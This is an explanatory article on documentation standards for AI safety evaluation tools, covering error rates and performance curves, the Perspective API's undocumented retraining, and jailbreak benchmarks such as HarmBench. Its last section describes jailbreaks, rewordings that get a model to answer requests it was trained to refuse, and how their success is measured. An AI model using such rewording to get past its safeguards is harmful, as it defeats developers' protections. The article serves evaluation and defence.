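# Documentation standards for AI safety evaluation tools: model cards, reproduction steps and performance curves

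## Evaluation tools, error rates and performance curves

AI safety evaluation measures whether an AI system produces harmful output, helps with dangerous tasks or otherwise behaves in ways its developers want to prevent. Nobody can read every answer that a large language model gives, so developers, governments and outside researchers rely on sets of test questions, software that poses them, and classifiers that grade or filter the answers. These evaluation tools make errors of their own, so a published safety figure depends on the tools as well as on the system under test. Documentation of the tools lets readers separate the tools' effect on the figure from the system's.

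### The kinds of evaluation tool

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. In safety work, the items are often requests that a model should refuse. A judge is a model or classifier that grades another model's outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Companies run it alongside a chatbot as a filter, and researchers also use it as a judge. A harness is the software that feeds test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them.

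Organisations use evaluation terms differently. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of AI measurement bodies from ten governments and blocs, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks put to a model, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "grader" for anything that scores an answer, whether a program, a model or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent but reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but their verdicts can change from run to run and need checking against human ones. People are slow and expensive. Anthropic also distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tests, from the agent harness, which gives a model the tools and instructions it needs to act on its own.

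An invented example shows how much each part matters. A developer sends 200 harmful requests to a chatbot through a guard model, which blocks 120 of them. Of the 80 that reach the chatbot, 20 draw a harmful answer and 60 a harmless one. The judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced harmful output, so the developer publishes a rate of 24 in 200, or 12%. The true rate is 20 in 200, or 10%. The variations that follow change one tool at a time and keep the chatbot the same.

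| Change | Answers flagged | Published attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Guard model off; the chatbot answers 60 of the 200 requests harmfully | 68 of 200 | 34% |
| Harness cuts answers short, which hides the harmful part of 10 of the 20 | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| New judge flags only complete instructions, which 10 answers contain | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Benchmark swaps half its requests for crude ones that the guard model always blocks | 12 of 200 | 6% |

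Published rates for the same chatbot range from 5% to 34%. Another problem arises when one guard model both filters and grades the answers. It will also grade any harmful answer it lets through as harmless, so the score doesn't count the harmful answers it misses.

Programming benchmarks give some idea of the size of the harness effect, because a test runner decides whether each answer passes. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the same saved answers scored 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points higher under a new test runner than under the original. This was partly because the original scorer could not parse the tests for eleven problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and gave every answer to them zero. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored other groups' models in its own harness and compared the results with the published figures. The median gap across 18 comparisons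 was about two points, but one model, Dream-7B, scored 44.5 on HumanEval against a published 57.9 because its makers' scripts generated or cleaned up the answers differently. A gap of two points rarely matters, but one of thirteen can reverse a ranking, and readers cannot tell from a score alone how much the harness affected it.

### What documentation can disclose

Documentation of an evaluation tool can cover four things: components, measured results, limitations and reproduction steps. Components are the versions of everything that produced the score, including the test items, the judge and its instructions, any guard model and the harness. Measured results are the error rates of the tool itself, not the score of the model under test, and the labelled data its makers used to measure them. Limitations are the conditions under which those error rates do not hold or nobody has checked them,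 such as other languages, longer conversations or new kinds of attack. Reproduction steps are the code, settings and order of operations that others need to obtain the same score. Much of this information often appears in a model card, a short structured document that describes a trained model's intended use, measured performance and limits.

In the invented example, a list of components would show that the guard model was on, and measured results would show that the judge misses a tenth of harmful answers and flags a tenth of harmless ones. The reproduction steps should state where the harness cuts answers off, and the limitations should state that the judge does not receive the text after the cutoff.

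NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, the scoring configuration and the generation settings. It also advises them to note whether safeguards were on and why, keep logs of both the judge and the tested model, and check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. Evaluators should also name the provider that hosted the model, according to NAAIMES, since two hosts can run the same model with different limits on text length or different numerical precision. NAAIMES wrote this advice mainly for capability tests and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards from its scope, but the list also applies to safety tests because every item on it can affect a safety score.

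Official templates for public documentation so far cover individual components better than whole systems. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers datasets, including evaluation datasets, and models. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. It leaves whole systems, and the classifiers that developers ship around a model, to future work on the ground that documentation practice for them is less mature. Such a template would fit a benchmark's data and presumably a guard model by itself, but not the combination of chatbot, guard model, judge and harness that produced the 12%.

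### Re-running, reproducing and replicating

"Reproduction" can mean three things. Re-running means executing the original code on the original data. Reproducing a result from its description means writing new code from the published account and checking whether it gives the reported result. Replicating a finding means investigating the same question with newly collected data.

Terminology is inconsistent, so a claim that somebody "reproduced" a safety result needs checking. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used the two words the other way round until it swapped them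 in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A "replicated" badge from early 2020 therefore means the same thing as a "reproduced" badge from later that year. ACM now uses "replicated" to mean that an independent group got the result with materials it developed entirely itself, which covers both new code and new data. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible.

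The National Academies expect near bit-for-bit agreement in many cases when an analysis is re-run, but language models often fall short of this. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) ran one model twice, two days apart, with identical serving settings and at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. None of the 160 answers was identical across the two runs. A plausible cause is that the software processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch alters the order in which the machine adds numbers, creating tiny rounding differences that can change which of two closely ranked words the model picks. Different wording need not change the score, but a demand for identical output will usually fail, so reproduction steps should give the range within which a repeated score ought to fall.

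In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported his attempts to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He counted an attempt as successful if he could confirm at least three quarters of the paper's claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%). Readability had the strongest association with success, while the release of code had no significant association. The percentage is weak evidence about research today because Raff chose the papers out of interest and all of them predate 2018. The finding about readability is more useful because it suggests that releasing code does not replace a clear account of what the code does.

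Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences they examined. They also describe, partly from their own experience, code that differs from the accompanying paper and processing steps that raise benchmark scores but are barely mentioned in the paper.

Three checks catch different faults in a safety tool. Re-running the harness catches a mistyped figure or a missing file, but it cannot expose a judge that mislabels answers, because the same judge will mislabel them again. Reproducing the results from the description shows whether the makers wrote down everything that matters. Only testing on new data can show whether a measured error rate holds for other items.

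### The two-by-two table and the error rates

Most guard models and many judges produce a score before a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) calculated its scores by taking the probabilities that a language model assigned to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as its next word and rescaling the two to add up to one. The tool then flags every item that scores above a threshold, for which the usual default is 0.5.

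Suppose a guard model scores ten messages, of which human reviewers have labelled four harmful and six harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags five. The two-by-two table sorts the messages by human label and by whether the model flagged them.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 1 false negative (FN) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

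All the common measures are ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all items | 4/10 = 40% |
| Recall, or true positive rate: share of harmful items that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/4 = 75% |
| False positive rate: share of harmless items that the tool flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/6 = 33% |
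| Precision: share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/5 = 60% |
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all items | 7/10 = 70% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 6/9 = 67% |

Precision and recall are easy to confuse. They have the same numerator, and *Limitations of ROC on Imbalanced Data* (2020) points out that their denominators differ in only one term: false positives for precision and false negatives for recall. The false positive rate divides false alarms by all harmless items, while precision depends on the number of false alarms relative to true alarms. F1 does not include true negatives. All these measures depend on the reviewers' labels, so when a message is mislabelled, a correct classification counts as an error by the tool.

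The same table describes a judge, and it allows a reader to correct a published score. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The share that the judge flags is then

q = r × p + f × (1 − p), which rearranges to p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the invented chatbot test, the judge flagged 24 of the 80 answers, so q is 0.30. With r at 0.90 and f at 0.10, p is 0.25, which matches the 20 answers that were truly harmful. If the developer had disclosed only that the judge was 90% accurate on those answers, the correction would be impossible. The eight wrong verdicts could all be false alarms, which would mean 16 harmful answers, or all be misses, which would mean 32. The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on this chatbot's answers as on its makers' test data, and a statement of limitations should address that assumption.

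### Two curves from ten messages

An operating point is one threshold together with the recall and false positive rate it produces. A performance curve plots the operating points for all thresholds. Sorting the messages from highest score to lowest and lowering the threshold past them one at a time gives the points needed to draw the curve by hand. Each row below gives the operating point when the tool flags that message and every message above it.

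| Score | Label | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.88 | harmful | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.81 | harmless | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.72 | harmful | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.64 | harmless | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.47 | harmless | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.39 | harmful | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.28 | harmless | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.15 | harmless | 100% | 83% | 44% |
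| 0.06 | harmless | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the tool flags nothing. Each harmful message the tool flags moves the line up by a quarter, and each harmless one moves it right by a sixth, until it reaches the top right corner. A perfect tool's curve would go straight up and then straight across. The curve of a tool that scored at random would follow the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

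The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, which can be counted directly for ten messages. The four harmful and six harmless messages form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The two top-scoring harmful messages each score above all six harmless ones, the third scores above five, and the fourth scores above three. The harmful message therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

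The precision-recall curve uses the same table, with recall now on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. A tool that flags nothing has an undefined precision of 0/0, so the starting point is set by convention; *Limitations of ROC on Imbalanced Data* sets it to 1. The curve ends at the base rate, here 40%, because the precision of a tool that flags everything equals the share of harmful items. Random scoring gives a flat line at that height. Between its ends, the curve can rise as well as fall. Precision drops to 67% at the third message and climbs back to 75% at the fourth, while the ROC curve never falls.

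Another way to report a curve is to give the recall at a fixed false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues write this as TPR@FPR = α, the recall when the threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below α. For the ten messages, recall is 75% at a limit of 20% and 50% at a limit of 10%. A limit of 1% would also give 50%, but that figure would mean little, because six harmless messages are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 10%.

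AUROC and performance at a fixed operating point measure different things. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) distinguish the ranking view from the deployment view. In the ranking view, a detector does well if it generally scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. In the deployment view, it has to allow or block each prompt at one threshold without stopping too many legitimate users. There is disagreement about which of these measures a tool's makers should publish, especially for guard models.

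### The base rate

Of the ten messages, 40% were harmful, a higher share than any ordinary chat service would have. If the same guard model is run on 4 harmful messages and 60 harmless ones, ten times as many harmless messages as before, with the same spread of scores, recall at the 0.5 threshold is still 3/4 and the false positive rate is still 1/3 (20 of 60). The ROC curve is also unchanged. Precision, however, falls from 60% (3 of 5 flagged messages) to 13% (3 of 23).

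This follows from the definitions. Recall looks only at harmful items and the false positive rate only at harmless ones, so neither depends on the mix. Precision draws on both groups. With b for the base rate,

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)).

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) draws a practical rule from this relation. Testers can collect enough items of each kind to estimate recall and the false positive rate well, then compute precision for any base rate, so the test set need not have the same mix as real traffic. Readers can also compute precision this way if the documentation gives both rates.

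In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations with a base rate of 0.1%, 100 are harmful. A tool with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%, so a reviewer would read about eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one. With a stricter threshold, the tool might have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would then raise 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 38%, but miss 40 harmful conversations instead of 10.

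| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 15% | 98.99% |
| Recall 60%, false positive rate 0.1% | 60 | about 100 | 38% | 46% | 99.86% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.90% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the first setting would have a precision of 98.9% instead of 8%. The tool and threshold are the same in both cases, so a precision published without its base rate is almost useless to a prospective user. Accuracy is an even worse guide. A tool that flags nothing classifies 99,900 of 100,000 conversations correctly, which gives it a higher accuracy (99.9%) than either setting that detects harmful conversations.

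## The Perspective API: a documented toxicity scorer that changed without notice

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to commercial face recognition and toxic-comment detection systems whose errors people discovered only after the systems were in use. They proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages, and they wrote two sample cards, one of which documents the toxicity classifier behind the Perspective API.

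Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free online service for websites that moderate comments. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers soon used the scores to grade language models as well. Jigsaw's retraining of the scoring model helped moderators, but it made the researchers' results impossible to compare over time.

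### The nine sections of a model card

| Section | What the maker should provide | The sample card for Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Jigsaw, 2017; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters; not for fully automated moderation or judgements about individuals |
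| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
| Metrics | Performance measures, thresholds, uncertainty | One measure, pinned AUC; no threshold |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, processing | Synthetic sentences built from templates |
| Training data | The same detail, or at least the distribution over groups | Proprietary; includes comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times with crowdsourced labels |
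| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Pinned AUC by identity term for versions 1 and 5 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Jigsaw's guiding values; the model ignores a commenter's history |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | The synthetic sentences cover few kinds of comment |

Mitchell and colleagues modelled the list of out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. In it, makers should name the ways users might misapply the model, such as running it on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

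Makers should also state which threshold they chose and why. Ideally, a digital card should have a slider that shows performance at other thresholds, each of which corresponds to a point on the ROC curve. For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates from the two-by-two table: the false positive rate, the false negative rate (the share of harmful items missed), the false discovery rate (the share of flagged items that are harmless) and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged items that are harmful). They also want makers to explain which errors they tried hardest to avoid, because interests differ. For example, the operator of a surveillance system wants few misses, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms.

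Results by group matter because a model can work well for women overall and for Black people overall but badly for Black women. The second sample card, for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, gives all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals, for men and women in two age groups. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, a fault that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

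Google's later outline, *Explore a model card*, has four broad headings: summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation. Thresholds and results by group no longer have their own headings.

### What the Perspective card measured

The card focuses on a fault that users discovered. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the first toxicity model did well on its test data, and Jigsaw had audited the human labels for accuracy, but users found that harmless comments scored as toxic when they contained identity terms. A second audit showed that most training comments with these terms were labeled "toxic", so the model had presumably learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity. In slides from a 2019 Jigsaw talk, for example, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82.

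Mitchell and colleagues tested for this fault by inserting different identity terms into template sentences. They compared version 1 of the classifier with version 5, the latest at the time. Pinned AUC for the word "gay" is the AUROC on a mixture of comments that contain the word and an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set. It drops if harmless comments containing "gay" score above toxic comments on other subjects. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update a model card with every release.

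Jigsaw's researchers soon found a flaw in the measure. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, compared version 1 with version 6 on about 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic. Pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.87 for version 1 and 0.96 for version 6. They then deleted half of the harmless sentences containing the word. This raised version 1's score to 0.91, although the model had not changed. Testers can balance templates, but in real comments the share of toxicity differs from group to group. A newspaper that computed pinned AUC on its own comments could therefore have mistaken an imbalance in its data for fairness in the model. Borkan and colleagues recommended the separate measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). One of these compares harmless comments that mention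 a group with toxic comments that do not, which isolates the false alarms users had complained about.

The card gives no recall or false positive rate at any threshold, and no results for real comments. A website that rejected every comment scoring above 0.8 could not have learned from the card how many harmless comments it was rejecting. Pinned AUC doesn't provide this information because, like any AUROC, it measures only ranking. The film festival sentence could keep its score of 0.82 without lowering pinned AUC, as long as toxic sentences scored higher. This may explain why *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that the then-current model gave identity terms much the same scores as in 2017, despite the large improvement in pinned AUC.

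### A judge for language models

RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset published in 2020, made Perspective a standard tool for scoring the toxicity of language models' output. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scoring range, each split into a prompt and a continuation. A tester gives a model the prompts, collects 25 continuations from it for each prompt and sends them to Perspective. A continuation counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. The two usual metrics are the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts (expected maximum toxicity), and the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation (toxicity probability).

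HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, uses 1,000 of these prompts with five continuations each. Its main measure is toxic fraction, the share of continuations that count as toxic. HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first section of the text instead of the score for the whole text. Its results would therefore not match those of the original procedure even if both were run on the same day.

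The 0.5 threshold was a convention, and no published recall or false positive rate on language-model output supported it. Comment moderators often used other thresholds. The Coral Project's plug-in for comment sections, for example, rejects comments above 0.8 by default.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes further mismatches between the tool and its new use. Jigsaw trained the classifier on online comments, while language models produce text of other lengths, topics and styles. A collection of books, for instance, received a higher average toxicity score than news or Wikipedia text, which more closely resembles Perspective's training data. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also concerns harm to readers who might leave a discussion, whereas many language-model benchmarks concern harm to the people a text describes. The sample card from 2019 offered little guidance on these problems,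 since it allowed a "wide range of use cases" and excluded two, neither of which was grading language models.

### The same text, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how far Perspective's scores had drifted. In early 2023, they used Perspective to rescore text that other researchers had already scored with it and published. The text was identical, so any difference in scores came from changes to Perspective. The table also includes a figure for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, from a summary of the study by Pozzobon (2023).

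| Text | Measure | Published | Rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Prompts that count as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| GPT-3, given toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI's text-curie-001, in HELM | Toxic fraction | 0.107 | 0.090 |
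| UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic | Expected maximum toxicity | 0.332 | 0.236 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% on these counts, slightly less than the 49% that Pozzobon and colleagues give. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Many of the largest changes were clearly improvements. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new model also caught compound swear words that the old one had missed. But these are the extreme cases, and the study had no human labels to show how many of the 10,000 reclassifications were corrections.

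HELM had scored its models at different times, and so in effect with different versions of the Perspective API. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of them and the rank for 24. Text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic. A change of 0.017 was enough because only about 0.02 had separated 20th place from 35th. The least toxic models hardly moved, but further down, HELM's toxicity ranking depended on when the models had been scored.

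The effect on research into safer models was more serious. The UDDIA paper had compared its new scores with older scores for rival methods, copied from a 2021 paper. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than in the published comparison, while a method called DAPT looked less toxic. The retrained classifier changed the methods' scores by different amounts, so researchers cannot correct old comparisons by subtracting a constant.

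Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and they sort the prompts by 2020 scores. Many prompts in the toxic group now count as non-toxic and probably draw milder continuations, so models look less toxic than they do when testers rescore the prompts as well.

Jigsaw ran a mailing list for announcements, but it warned there that it could not notify users of every update and that scores might change unannounced. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain UDDIA's drop. They asked makers of such services to version their models and report updates consistently, and asked researchers to publish the generated text with its scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they proposed a control set of fixed texts to rescore at each addition. Detecting a change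 this way takes little work, but the control set cannot restore the old scale, so if the control scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every earlier model.

Researchers continued to use Perspective after the warning. Ai2, a research institute, later helped build a benchmark of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages and again used Perspective to measure toxicity. Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes still used the service in *Profiling digital hate* in July 2026, though they combined several of its scores, such as those for insults and threats, instead of relying on one.

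### A survey of 241 papers

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, first posted in April 2026 and later revised) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Of these, 140 used Perspective as an instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 compared it with other classifiers, and 18 were critiques. The breakdown is less certain than the total, because a language model that checked the first author's labels agreed on whether to include a paper in 97% of cases but on its type of use in only 80%.

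Hartmann and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. One is that silent retraining made results incomparable. Another is that researchers made claims the tool could not support. Some used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility, which are different from toxicity. Against human labels of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, the score's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions to annotators accepted either condition. The system also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

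The scores were easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic, while most comment sections contain far less toxicity. If the scores were accurate probabilities on such balanced data, a comment scoring 0.8 on a website where 5% of comments are toxic would have about a 17% chance of being toxic. The lower base rate divides the comment's odds of being toxic by 19, from 4:1 to 4:19.

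In the remaining kind of failure, researchers could measure disparities but not explain them. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word received 0.10, while the same insult in English received 0.97. Perspective also flagged African-American English too often. The cause might be the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments they labelled, but Jigsaw did not document these well enough for outsiders to tell.

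Using one tool at several stages made such errors harder to see. Some developers used Perspective to filter their training data and then to grade the finished model. If the tool wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes some of the text written in that dialect, and the model's Perspective score doesn't show that this happened.

Hartmann and colleagues propose that researchers build and govern their own measurement tools, and they list ten requirements. The technical requirements are citable versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, context as part of the input, scores that reflect disagreement among annotators, and separate validation for each language. The governance requirements are independence from the systems under evaluation, open weights and training data, a role for affected communities, outside audits, and funding from several institutions. They found no available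 classifier that has both citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures. They did not test a successor against the list or estimate what one would cost. They caution that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse.

### The closure and the case for a maintained service

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen and its own mission is moving to new challenges. It will not help users migrate to other tools.

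For much of its life, the service was valuable to the people Jigsaw built it for. According to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*, The New York Times had been able to moderate comments on only about 10% of its articles and had closed comments on the rest. It worked with Jigsaw to build a tool that uses Perspective's scores to help moderators sort comments. By February 2021, the service was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). A small website could use it for free, without running a model or hiring anyone to retrain one.

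Moderators also had good reason to want retraining, since accurate scores for new comments matter much more to them than consistency with last year's scores. Slurs and coded language change, and people alter spellings to get past filters. The model in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) doesn't rely on a fixed vocabulary, so it handles unfamiliar spellings more flexibly. It outperformed strong baselines in tests with disguised words, emoji-based hate and mixtures of languages. Freezing the original version for everyone would have preserved the false alarms about gay and lesbian people.

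This is a strong reason to retrain the model but a weak reason to do it without notice. A moderator who keeps a threshold of 0.8 while the scores drift will reject a different share of comments without intending to. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, had already dealt with this problem in ORES, its free service for spotting damaging edits. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES & notes (August 19th, 2016)* (2016) shows a version number with each score. After retraining on the same data, one edit's probability of being damaging fell from 0.29 to 0.18, and the version changed from 0.1.1 to 0.1.2. ORES also published thresholds for particular levels of recall, 0.173 for 90% and 0.492 for 75%, in a form that programs could read automatically after each update.

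Users can tell from a version number that a model has changed, and version pinning lets them keep calling the old one. Google Cloud's *Class ModelVersion (2.17.2)* documents this option for another Google service that moderates text, where callers can choose model version 1 or 2. Jigsaw had numbered versions in 2019, when Borkan and colleagues compared two of them, but by 2026 Perspective exposed no public version number.

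Running old models costs money, so a free service can't reasonably keep every version available forever. But if other people publish a tool's scores, its maker should at least return a version number with every score, describe each change and keep old versions available for a stated period. Moderators could use the newest version by default, while researchers could pin an older one until they finished their study.

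### What better documentation could have prevented

| Failure | What a fuller card could have done | What else was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with unknown error rates | Given recall and false positive rates across thresholds | Users' own tests on other kinds of text |
| Text beyond 501 characters ignored | Stated the limit | Nothing |
| Use for hate speech, incivility or model output | Named these uses as untested | Validation by the researchers |
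| Higher scores for German text | Given results by language | Access to training data and labels to find the cause |
| Scores changed by retraining | Dated and described each version | Old versions that users could still call |
| One tool both filtered and graded | Warned against it | A second, independent judge |
| Closure of the service | Given the closing date | Archived weights or a new owner |

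Omissions are the easiest of these failures to prevent. Researchers would have known to split long texts if the documentation had included one sentence about the 501-character limit. A curve of recall against false positive rate would have given them a basis for choosing between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8.

Warnings are less dependable because users can ignore them. The sample card ruled out fully automated moderation, and Jigsaw's later card listed automated moderation as a "use to avoid", yet the Coral plug-in rejected comments on the score alone by default. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card also depends on its maker's honesty, and recommended outside audits alongside it.

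Documentation alone could not have made the 2020 and 2023 scores comparable. Researchers would only have learned from a perfect model card for each version that their old results were out of date. To compare a new language model with an old one, they needed either the old classifier or the old model's generated text, which they could rescore. Rescoring is possible only if researchers published that text and the API is still running.

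Hartmann and colleagues, working outside Jigsaw, have archived Perspective's scores for 77 datasets containing 5.9 million pieces of text. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and released them with the time of each query, the nearest substitute for a version number. Other researchers can use the archive to check a new classifier against Perspective on those texts, but they can't use it to score the output of a new language model. For that they would need the weights, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release along with the annotation guidelines.

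Releasing Perspective's weights would preserve the scorer but not keep it up to date. Someone would still have to retrain it for moderators, and a new owner would need money to do so. Meta made a similar transfer in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit consortium MLCommons. Shared ownership could have kept Perspective running after Jigsaw lost interest, but researchers would still have needed fixed versions, because a consortium can also retrain a model without notice.

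## Automated judges in jailbreak benchmarks

A jailbreak rewords or alters a request so that a language model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreak benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks succeed, in order to compare models or jailbreak methods. Perspective could score a text in isolation, but a jailbreak judge has to decide whether an answer fulfils a particular harmful request. Researchers disagree about what counts as fulfilling a request and how well judges can recognize it.

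### From answers to an attack success rate

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) divides evaluation into three steps. A jailbreak method turns each harmful request into test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a judge compares each answer with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of these scores.

The simplest judge checks answers against a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot help". It counts every answer without one of these phrases as a success, including gibberish and answers to some other question. More elaborate judges need a definition of success, and benchmarks define it differently. HarmBench counts an answer if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a malicious program with bugs is a success. Mazeika and colleagues designed it this way to measure a model's safeguards separately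 from its skill. StrongREJECT counts only help that would be useful to the person asking. Both definitions are reasonable, but the same buggy program can be a success under one and a failure under the other.

Even a judge that detects compliance perfectly can produce a misleading success rate if the benchmark's requests aren't clearly forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from another benchmark against OpenAI's usage policy. One clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

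Answer length and the number of attempts per request are set outside the judge but affect its results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could change phrase-based success rates by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512. If a benchmark counts a request as broken when any of 50 answers succeeds, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one when all 50 are harmless, assuming independent errors.

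### The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges

The HarmBench judge is a version of Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. Mazeika and colleagues first collected human labels for 600 answers and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its judgments agreed well with the labels. They then used GPT-4 to train the smaller model over 15 rounds, each time adding answers on which the two models disagreed. They wanted a judge that researchers could download, because a commercial model can change without warning, as Perspective did. They also trained a second judge for people developing jailbreak methods, so that nobody would tune a method against the judge that produces the final score.

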